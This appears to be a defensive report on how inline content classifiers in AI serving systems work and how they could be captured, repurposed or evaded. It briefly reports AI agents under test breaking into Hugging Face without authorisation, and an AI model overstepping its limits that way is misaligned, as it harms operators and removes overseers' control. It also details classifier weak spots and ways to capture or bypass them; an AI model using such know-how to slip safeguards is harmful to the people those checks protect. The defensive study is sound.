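# Security of content classifiers inside AI serving systems: how they can be taken over or put to other uses

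## What inline classifiers are and what they can do to a request

An inline classifier is an automated component that sits between an AI model and its users. It scores prompts or answers and, before the user gets the result, can let a message through, record it, stop it, alter it or send it to a different model. Companies that serve large language models add these filters because training a model to refuse is not robust enough by itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The classifier needs its own protection because it reads every message and can interfere with any of them, which makes it useful to an attacker however accurate it is.

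### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a chat assistant why a network service keeps crashing and attaches a log file. The request first reaches a gateway, a proxy that routes requests to one or more models and often holds the keys, filters and logs for all of them. Software behind the gateway then combines the operator's instructions, the earlier turns, the attachment and any web search results into the full text that the model will read.

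An input check scores the text that goes into the model. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, the check covers memory, files, search results and content from connected services as well as the user's latest message, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. This means a sentence on someone else's web page can trigger it. Some designs, such as the standalone filter in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), finish this check before the model receives anything. Others build it into the serving engine, the program that runs the model. In *PGuard* (2026), the guard scores the prompt during the model's first pass over it and finishes before the model produces the first word of its answer.

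The model then writes its answer one token at a time, each token being a word or a piece of one. Most services stream the tokens to the user as they appear, so an output check has to judge unfinished text. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reads a short policy statement, the prompt and the answer so far, and estimates the probability of harm again at every token. Older output checks read only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them at Anthropic with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt first and then reads each batch of new tokens alongside the prompt.

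When a score exceeds the threshold, the pipeline stops the stream, takes the action the operator has assigned to that verdict, and logs the event. The programmer with the crashing service normally notices none of this.

### Three designs, and how providers combine them

The text classifier design that needs the least compute is a small network trained to sort text into categories. One such model in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) handled 193.6 requests per second on a single data-centre graphics card, with a median delay of 480 milliseconds under load. This kind of classifier receives only the text that the pipeline passes to it.

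A guard model is a language model used as a classifier. Its input is also only text, but it can take in longer context, and the input can include its policy, the written rules or category list that say what to flag. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates a short label tied to the policy. Its successor instead reads a score off the network's last layer, because generating a label at every token would multiply the computation. The successor's policy is a one-paragraph definition of safe and unsafe answers plus a list of 27 categories. Editing that text might change the verdicts without retraining, though how much would depend on how closely the trained guard follows it.

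The third design, the activation probe, does not read text. As a language model processes each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those. The simplest kind is a single weighted sum,

p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where ψ stands for the activations at the current token, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The expensive part, computing ψ, has already happened. For a 27-billion-parameter model Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small external classifier. The difference shows up in waiting time as well: *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate guard models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 4 extra milliseconds for a probe that shares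 the main model's own pass.

A probe reads the main model's internal representation of the request, or activations, which no text filter can do. A developer who builds on another company's model cannot read its activations, as *Exstill* (2026) points out, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) stresses that a probe is tied to one version of the model. Small design choices also affect how many attacks a probe catches. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A redesigned probe that looked at short windows missed 3%. The main consequence for security is that a probe has to run where the model runs, while a text classifier can run anywhere along the path, including at a gateway operated by a third party.

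Large providers now put the designs in series. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. Their replacement uses a probe to check every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned guard model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the guard's, with both outputs taken before conversion to a probability. In a month-long shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one for every 110 escalated. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier.

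Google's cascade uses a probe to score each request. The request passes if the score is below a lower threshold, is flagged if it is above an upper one, and goes to a full language model if it falls between them. Kramár and colleagues measured fewer errors from the cascade than from either component alone when the language model handled 8% of cases, though the error bars were wide. A cascade built on Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request.

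In both systems, the stronger classifier runs only if the probe's score is high enough, so whoever controls the probe also controls what reaches the stronger classifier. The systems' accuracy figures do not show this dependence.

### From verdict to action

A verdict by itself changes nothing for the user. The operator decides what follows from it, and the possibilities run roughly from mild to severe:

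1. Record the exchange. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable tier of models for 30 days, flagged or not, under a rule that it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
2. Warn the user, and let the request proceed.
3. Block the request or cut off the answer. In some categories Anthropic's customers pay for the refused request all the same.
4. Fall back, which means sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
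5. Rewrite the prompt or the answer, or otherwise change its quality. A blocked user at least knows that something happened; here there may be no sign. Anthropic's first plan for Fable 5 included a hidden measure of this family, which the company withdrew after protests, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts.
6. Suspend the account, so that the effect outlasts the request. Influence can run the other way as well: Anthropic is working "account trust signals" into its safeguards, so an account's standing may bear on its next verdict.
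7. Report to a third party. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts of significant misuse patterns. The promise does not mention naming individual users.

The ranking is by consequence for the user, and the order in the middle is debatable. For example, silently rewriting one sentence may do less damage than refusing a request in an emergency.

### Visible fallback in Fable 5 and Opus 5

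Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities ("distillation"), and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity filter as a cascade of the kind above, in which a probe screens all traffic, then its verdict is combined with that of a separate language model to decide whether to block. In the company's apps, a blocked request goes automatically to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal with a category by default and have to opt in to fallback.

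Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes how a substitute model takes over when a classifier fires. In the default mode, the server picks the substitute by category, and Anthropic does not publish that routing model by model. If the classifier fires halfway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the partial text, and a marker in the response shows where its output begins. For about an hour afterwards, the server may send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute, recognising the conversation by a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its earlier part. Those turns carry no marker because no model declined them, so a developer has to check the model's name and the record of attempts to notice the switch.

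The fallback is visible, but it is easier for some people to see than for others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to tell Fable 5's answers from Opus 4.8's. It can also be hard to tell whether the classifier blocked a request or the model itself refused. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that both arrive under the same heading and that only the category field distinguishes them.

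Opus 5, the less powerful model, has narrower rules. Anthropic sends its flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, applies no fallback to biology requests, and blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Sensitive biology requests to the newer Opus 5.5 do fall back to Opus 5. Users can turn off automatic model switching, in which case a flagged conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose another model.

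These rules can be changed. In Fable 5's first days, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a downgrade. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a wide safety margin, blocking much that was probably harmless in order to miss less that was harmful. By August the company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its collection of written rules, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The retraining changed what was blocked for every user without involving the main model, and the system was working as designed.

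### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. According to Anthropic's developer page *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the difference is that Fable 5 includes the safety classifiers and Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

Tests in the system card show how much that difference matters. When asked to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials. Opus 4.8, the fallback model for flagged requests at launch, succeeded in 8.8%. In another test of exploit-writing, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. For this kind of work, the verdict therefore determines whether the user gets a much stronger or a much weaker model. If someone could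 turn the classifier off for one account, that account would have something close to Mythos 5 without anyone having to steal the weights.

This is why classifier failures became more serious in 2026. When an older classifier failed, the user got a model that many people could use anyway. But Anthropic released Fable 5's level of capability to the public only on the condition that it had classifiers, and in June a reported way around them was enough to prompt a US export-control order. By autumn, classifiers that can decline a request had spread to six Claude models listed in the developer documentation, including the small Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also has programmes that grant looser rules to verified security and biology organisations, so somebody now maintains lists of exemptions.

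### Capture, repurposing and evasion

Capture means someone other than the accountable operator gains power over what the classifier flags, does or records. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and adds an accomplice to the exemption list has captured part of the system, even if no other user notices a change.

Repurposing means using a classifier for something other than its declared purpose, and it can happen with or without capture. For example, an employer might install a filter to protect staff who write about self-harm, then consult its flags when deciding on promotions. The employer can do this without anyone breaking into the filter or changing how it works.

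Evasion means getting prohibited content past a classifier that is working as intended, for example by disguising a forbidden question as a riddle. It is a different problem with its own large literature.

An attacker who wants to capture a classifier can target several parts of the system. The surrounding code carries requests to the classifier and verdicts away from it, so changing that code can make a correct verdict irrelevant. The weights determine how the classifier scores a text. The policy defines what counts as a violation, the threshold sets how high a score must be to trigger a flag, and the actions determine what happens to the person flagged. An attacker who only reads the verdicts and logs can still learn who asked about what. The operator changes the weights, policy, threshold, exemptions and actions through a set of interfaces called the control plane, and anyone with sufficient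 access to it can change them in the same way.

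## Who could turn a classifier to other ends: threat models and precedents

Control-plane access is the most direct way to redirect a classifier, but some attackers start with much less access, and others already have authority over the whole system. A threat model describes what access an attacker starts with, what they could do with it and how they might be detected. Sorting attackers by starting access makes sense because a provider can limit access but can only guess at motives.

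### Seven actors and what each can reach

An outside user can learn roughly where a classifier's threshold lies by sending many variants of a request and comparing the responses. A user who gains access to someone else's account can send requests that get that account flagged. A third party without an account may be able to get a user's request blocked by planting text in a web page or emailed document that the user asks the model to read.

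A supplier provides something the operator uses but did not make, such as gateway software, training data or finished weights. Suppliers can also be victims, as when attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway package. Weights are especially hard to inspect because they can contain a second function that ordinary tests never trigger.

An intruder on the machines that run the model and classifier can read requests or change what happens after the classifier gives a verdict. The intruder could be an AI agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face without authorisation.

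Insiders and governments can turn a classifier to other ends without breaking in. An employee with control-plane rights can use an ordinary login to add an exemption, edit the policy or look up a user's record. Company leaders can tell that employee to do so, and a government may be able to order the company to do so and to keep the order secret. Leaders who give the classifier a new purpose have repurposed it rather than captured it, because they are the accountable operator. A government that dictates what the classifier flags has captured it, even if every step was lawful.

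| Actor | Part reached at the start | Possible effect | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Inputs, plus whatever the response reveals about the verdict | Maps the threshold; draws flags onto someone else's account | The operator, if it looks for odd patterns by account |
| Third party whose documents or images reach the classifier | Part of one user's input | Gets that user's request blocked, downgraded or recorded | The user may see the block, but rarely its cause |
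| Supplier of code, data or weights | Surrounding code, training data or weights, before installation | Puts hidden behaviour into every copy | Possibly nobody until an audit or an accident |
| Intruder in the serving environment | Surrounding code, verdicts and logs; sometimes weights and control plane | Reads traffic, overrides verdicts, adds new actions | Security staff, unless the intruder has altered their tools |
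| Employee with control-plane rights | Policy, threshold, exemptions and actions; often logs | Exempts an accomplice, targets a person or topic, reads records | A colleague who reviews changes |
| Company leadership | Every part, by instruction | Gives the classifier a new purpose for all users | Staff; outsiders only if the effect is visible |
| Government with legal power | Whatever the law lets it order | Adds people or topics to flag, demands records | The company's lawyers; users only if the company may tell them |

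An attacker can move between rows. An outside user who steals an administrator's password gains the employee's powers, and a government can hack a foreign company that it has no authority to command. The last column is the most speculative. Telephone and internet companies have run components that inspect or copy other people's traffic for much longer than AI companies have, and four cases from their networks show who did notice.

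### Vodafone Greece, 2004 to 2005

Telephone companies build wiretapping into their switches so that police with a warrant can use it. In the Ericsson switches that Vodafone Greece used, one component copied a call onto a second line. A separate program let staff enter court orders and recorded each request. Anyone who compared that record with the switch's own list of taps could find a tap without a warrant. In *The Athens Affair* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis explain that Vodafone received the copying component in a software upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program. Its switches could therefore tap calls, but there was no list of warrants to check the taps against.

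In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed extra software on three of the switches, and in October on a fourth. Ericsson designed these switches to accept patches while running, because a restart would cut off calls. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code. Their software called the copying component directly, stored the list of target numbers in memory hidden from the rest of the switch, and kept itself out of the listing of active programs. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also falsified the checksums, the short codes that technicians use to confirm that software is unchanged. A back door let the intruders turn off both the transaction log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

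The software tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, activists, and an employee of the US embassy. Copies of the calls went to a group of "shadow" mobile phones, which also received information about the callers' locations by text message.

The operation ended because of a bug in a software update the intruders made on 24 January 2005, which stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the failures, and Ericsson's engineers found the target numbers in one of the snapshots that a switch regularly takes of its own memory. They then reconstructed the equivalent of 6,500 lines of code.

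Vodafone disabled the software on 7 March, three days after Ericsson reported it. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that this almost certainly warned the intruders and cost the police a chance to locate the shadow phones. But by their own timeline, the phones made no further calls after 4 March, the day of Ericsson's report, which complicates the argument. The timing might point to someone with inside knowledge, or it might be a coincidence. Much of the evidence that could have settled the question was gone. Vodafone kept the transaction logs for only five days, wiped other access logs in an upgrade that July, and destroyed the visitors' book for one site under its normal retention rules. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006. Nobody had identified the culprits when the article appeared.

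The case belongs in the intruder's row, but may also belong in others. A contractor based in Athens had written much of Ericsson's switch software for 15 years, so many current and former developers there had the necessary skills. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an inside job. The operator's staff were poorly placed to notice the intrusion because the intruders had rewritten the commands that staff used to inspect the system. The supplier's engineers were the first to find anything, when they examined a copy of the memory away from the running switch.

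### Salt Typhoon, 2024 to 2026

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US authorities link to the Chinese state. It breached at least nine large American telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* reports that the group got in through flaws in network equipment such as Fortinet devices and Cisco routers. Once inside, it reportedly gained access to a system that US authorities use to process court-authorised data requests, according to teiss' *FBI, CISA confirm China-linked cyber espionage targeting US telecoms, government*.

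The wiretap systems were one of the group's several targets, according to a senior FBI official in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* quotes a White House official as saying that the group also recorded the calls of "very senior" American political figures. The group may have made those recordings without using the wiretap systems, because it had wide access to the carriers' networks.

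The American and Greek intrusions posed different threats. In Athens, the intruders used a tapping function to create new taps. Someone who can read a carrier's system for handling warrants can learn from the warrant requests whom the authorities are watching, without tapping anyone. An AI provider's records of flagged requests could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service in the same way.

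It is unclear whether the intrusion is over. Verizon and AT&T announced in December 2024 that they had contained it, according to the encyclopedia article *Salt Typhoon*, and in June 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell asked both companies for documents supporting this. Two months later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), and American and foreign partners published a warning about Chinese state-sponsored groups that seek long-term access to networks and whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. In March 2026 the FBI dealt with suspicious activity on its own networks. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* reports that an anonymous source told CNN the activity had affected systems for managing wiretaps and surveillance warrants. The FBI named no culprit, and the link to Salt Typhoon is press speculation.

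In August 2026 a House committee reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States after regulators had barred them from providing service. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers, which suggests a link but does not show that the carrier took part. In November Gallagher described a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA and withheld from the public for four years, that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that Congress could have prevented the hacks if the report had been published in time. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness it identified, an old signalling protocol, for some early reconnaissance but not to break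 in, so fixing that weakness alone would probably not have kept them out.

This case also belongs in the intruder's row, and it adds a difficulty the table leaves out. After the carriers noticed the intruders, outsiders had no good way to confirm that the intruders were gone. A company that found someone inside its classifier service would also be asked to prove that the intruder was gone.

### The Great Cannon, 2015

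China's national censorship system, the Great Firewall, watches traffic from the side. When it detects a banned request, it sends forged messages to make both ends disconnect, but it cannot hold back data that is already on its way. In March 2015, a different system on the same network links acted more aggressively. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) analysed this system and named it the Great Cannon.

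The Great Cannon sat in the path of the traffic, so it could drop a request and send its own reply. It looked for requests from browsers outside China for certain scripts, the small programs that web pages load, from the Chinese search company Baidu. Many unrelated websites carry Baidu's advertising and analytics code. The Cannon let about 98.25% of these requests through and answered the other 1.75% with a malicious script that made the visitor's browser join a flood of traffic against a chosen target.

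The targets were servers rented by GreatFire.org, a group that helps people get around Chinese censorship, and two pages it ran on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a 20-hour sample of GreatFire's logs, Citizen Lab counted 16.6 million requests from 13,183 internet addresses, about two thirds of them in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only 18 requests came from mainland China, as one would expect if the injection happened at the border. GreatFire said the attack was exceptionally expensive. *China's Great Cannon*, a notice from the Open Technology Fund, which supports GreatFire, gives the length of the attacks as five days, though Citizen Lab observed the activity until 8 April.

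In Citizen Lab's view, there was "compelling" evidence that the Chinese government ran the Cannon. The Cannon and the Firewall operated on the same links in the networks of two different companies, and the packets they forged had the same unusual numbering, which suggests shared code. Chinese officials deflected questions about the Cannon, and Baidu denied that its servers had been compromised.

The Cannon was a separate system, not a censorship filter turned into a weapon. The Firewall went on censoring as usual throughout. The Cannon would have made a poor censor, because it looked at only the first data packet in each connection and ignored addresses next to its targets. Citizen Lab also found no sign that the two systems used the same device to inject traffic. They shared a position on the network and, in all likelihood, an owner. For AI, the precedent is therefore more relevant to the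 government and company leadership rows than to the classifier's own security. Whoever has the authority to put a classifier in the path of every request can put something else next to it, and an audit of the classifier alone would miss the addition.

The enlisted visitors had little chance of noticing, because most of their requests worked normally and the page they wanted came from somewhere else. After the victims noticed, outside researchers worked out the mechanism by sending tens of thousands of test requests. Citizen Lab also warned that a simple configuration change would let the operator send malware to one chosen person instead of enlisting strangers, though the researchers had not observed this use.

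### Censorship middleboxes, 2021

A middlebox is a device between two computers that inspects their traffic and may block or change it. National censors use them, and so do companies that filter employees' web access. Bock, Alaraj and colleagues showed in *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification* (USENIX Security, 2021) that an outsider with no access to these devices can make them attack someone else.

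The attacker forges the return address on a small request so that a third computer sends its much larger reply to the victim. Enough of these replies overwhelm the victim's connection. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, normally prevents this because the two sides must exchange opening messages before sending any content, and a forger who never sees the replies can't complete that exchange. Many middleboxes skip this check because they often see only one direction of the traffic. When a forged request names a forbidden website, the middlebox sends its block page to the victim.

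To find out how common the flaw was, Bock, Alaraj and colleagues (2021) used an automated search on 184 censoring devices and found five patterns of messages that drew large responses. They then scanned the whole IPv4 address space 35 times, once for each combination of the five patterns and seven test conditions. Hundreds of thousands of addresses returned more than 100 times as much data as they received. A few never stopped sending, because the victim's automatic rejection of each unwanted message set off another block page. Among national systems, the Great Firewall multiplied traffic by only about 1.5 and Saudi Arabia's filter by about 20. Even a national filter that amplifies traffic only slightly causes trouble for the victim, because the flood can appear to come from any address in the country.

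Attackers began using the method within months. Akamai's *TCP Middlebox Reflection* reports attacks on banking, travel, gaming, media and web-hosting businesses, with peaks that grew from 50 megabits to 11 gigabits per second. Akamai considered even the largest relatively small. Shadowserver's *Over 18.8 million IPs vulnerable to Middlebox TCP reflection DDoS attacks* (2022) reports that a worldwide scan that April found 18.8 million addresses that responded to the probes. The median response was only six to nine times the size of the request, so the enormous multipliers in the original paper apply to a small minority of addresses. Bock and colleagues doubted that the problem would ever be fixed completely, because some governments would have to pay for changes that weaken their own censorship.

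This kind of flooding does not carry over well to AI services, because a classifier's refusal goes back to the account that sent the request, and an attacker would need a stolen key to send requests in someone else's name. A companion study, *Your Censor is My Censor* (Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021), is a better match. Some censors keep blocking a connection, including its harmless traffic, for up to a few minutes after they see a forbidden request. If an attacker forges such a request in the victim's name, the censor cuts the victim off from the server. The researchers tried this on their own computers, with servers in China, Iran and Kazakhstan and "victims" in Australia, India, Ireland, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In each censoring country they could block every victim at least once, though not reliably from every place. Keeping up the block in China took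 only about 13 bits per second, and the researchers found no way for the victim or the server to stop it.

Claude's fallback can similarly last for about an hour after one flag. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get text into the victim's conversation, which is harder than forging an address. A planted document or web page could do it, so the table gives third parties their own row.

### Where the comparison with classifiers holds and where it fails

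An inline classifier has the same central position and broad view as a telephone switch, and it also handles unencrypted content, which is the weakness the Greek intruders exploited. Vodafone encrypted calls over the radio link but not inside its core network, so the intruders attacked the switches. An AI provider has to decrypt a request before the model or a text classifier can read it. Encrypting web traffic to Chinese sites would have stopped the Great Cannon from replacing scripts, but encrypting the connection to an AI provider doesn't protect against an attacker who is already on the provider's machines.

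The power to alter traffic is also comparable where the pipeline can rewrite an answer or switch models. A single change reaches every user, as the retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier did, so someone who took control of the retraining process could also make changes that reach everyone.

The comparison is weaker for verdicts. The Greek software had the switch copy a call if the phone number was on an exact list. A classifier estimates a probability from text, so an attacker who changed the weights to catch one person would miss some of that person's requests and catch some of other people's. Changing the weights is therefore a poor way to target individuals unless the attacker can also arrange for a distinctive trigger. Changes to the code around the classifier can be as exact as the Greek list, for example an exemption list or a rule that sends one account's requests elsewhere.

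Uncertain verdicts can also hide an attack. A phone tap without a warrant is plainly wrong once someone finds it, but a blocked harmless request looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its trial, or 50 requests per 100,000. If an attacker made such a system block one more harmless request per 100,000, total flags would rise by 2%, which staff could easily attribute to a change in what people were asking.

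The other weak point is that many classifiers can only block. In Athens the intruders did not need to write an interception function, because the upgrade had already put one on the switches. Someone who takes over a classifier that outputs only "allow" or "stop" can deny people service or let an accomplice through, but cannot use that output to copy or rewrite a conversation. To do more, the attacker would have to add code to the pipeline and find a way to send data out, and each step gives the operator another chance to notice. The study of lingering censorship shows that blocking can do harm by itself, but an intruder can do much less with a classifier that only blocks than with one that can also rewrite answers or send copies elsewhere.

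## Compromise of the gateway and serving software

Companies that use several AI models often send all their requests through one gateway and install their own filters there, in addition to any the model provider runs. One of the most popular gateways is LiteLLM, an open-source program found in about a third of cloud environments, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study by the security company Wiz.

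A gateway like this stores provider keys, filter settings and the routing rules that decide which model gets a request. Every prompt and answer passes through it in readable form, and many gateways also connect to outside tools such as databases and code repositories. An attacker who steals the keys can use them immediately, for example to run expensive models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The filter settings and routing rules are harder to turn into money, but an attacker who can change them controls what the filter checks and which model answers.

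A filter can also leak the keys without an attacker. LiteLLM (2026) describes a March 2026 bug that occurred when a company's custom filter returned the whole request in its result. The gateway copied that result into its logs, including the sender's credentials in plain text, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could read them.

### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a scanner that finds known security flaws in software. On 19 March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version, v0.69.4. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy inside automated builds, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A build that specified an older version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious one.

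LiteLLM scanned its own code with Trivy during its build process. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build script fetched the newest Trivy release every time without checking the file against a known fingerprint. The malicious scanner searched for credentials wherever it ran. The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of installable Python software, traces the next step of the attack to a publishing token exposed this way (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anyone who holds such a token can upload new versions under the project's name.

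The attackers appear to have uploaded malicious versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build process. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

### The malicious releases of 24 March 2026

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. In both versions, the attackers had hidden code in the file that runs the gateway, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM.

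The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys used to log in to other machines, and the contents of environment variables, where software often stores secrets. It encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the code tried to spread to other servers in the same cluster and could install a back door that checked for further programs to run.

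Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack because his computer ran out of memory. The startup file launched a new copy of Python, which ran the file again and launched another copy, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes this loop as an accident. As in the Athens wiretapping case, a bug in the intruders' software exposed them. Version 1.82.7 did not contain the startup file, so the attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer if they had stopped there.

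By 13:03 UTC, someone using the project owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion of the warning, and hundreds of bots had flooded it with messages, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very probably controlled the LiteLLM author's accounts.

Accounts of how long the releases were available range from 40 minutes to about three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026) repeat that figure in *Security Townhall Updates*. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 79 minutes from the upload to the first user report and about 72 more to the quarantine. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI received the uploads and imposed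 the quarantine itself. It implies that the exposure ended at about 13:11. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems. The packages had been deleted by then, and the later cutoff leaves a sensible margin for a security check.

The download counts differ too. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported over 40,000, but PyPI later counted more than 119,000. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version by default. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so neither count measures how many organisations were affected. A better indication came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco,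 as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports.

The attack did not affect customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, because that image specified the exact version of each component. The March releases therefore probably reached developers' computers and build systems more often than gateways in use. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and stopped all releases for a week. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, it also rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and short-lived credentials.

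### The second compromise, October 2026

These changes did not prevent another malicious release seven months later. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to 27 May, when a file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's experimental systems was mistakenly added to a public code repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

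On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the experimental system and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker control of all the company's code repositories and a way to steal similar tokens from two engineers. The attacker tried to get a change to the release process approved in the normal way and, when that failed, used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

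A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to publish fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the original rule anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.

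On 21 October LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. Checking the signature would not have revealed the malicious code, because the signature only confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM. This time the attack also reached the Docker images, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable", so a gateway in use that updated itself could have installed it.

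Several security companies detected the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). LiteLLM's staff learned of it more than an hour later. The copy on PyPI stayed up for an hour and 44 minutes and the Docker images for about two and a half hours, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites a Wiz estimate of roughly 49,000 downloads.

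The October code searched for AI coding tools' login files and tried to read provider credentials and model settings from the gateway's database. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models they could reach.

### Whether the attackers altered any filters

The investigators of both compromises describe credential theft, and none reports a changed filter, verdict or routing rule. In October the attackers added three startup files to the package without changing the gateway's application code, according to researchers cited by TecnoAndroid. In March they added the credential stealer to the gateway's main file.

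This is reasonable evidence that altering filters was not the purpose of either attack, but filters could still have been changed on individual machines. The March malware could install a back door that fetched further programs. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Microsoft, also describes remote code loading in the October attack. The October program checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. That file was empty when researchers at the security company Socket looked at it on 21 October, but the attacker could have filled it in later. A company busy replacing stolen keys may also not think to compare its filter settings with an older copy.

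An accident in July 2026 suggests how long a subtle change could last. LiteLLM released a version that moved certain instructions to a different place within each request. The answers were still correct, but for customers using one coding tool through Amazon's service, the change stopped the provider from reusing earlier work, and their daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level. LiteLLM fixed the fault after six days. The only symptoms were higher bills and a drop in measured reuse, and switching off a filter for one account would cause neither.

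### Filter settings as a way into the gateway

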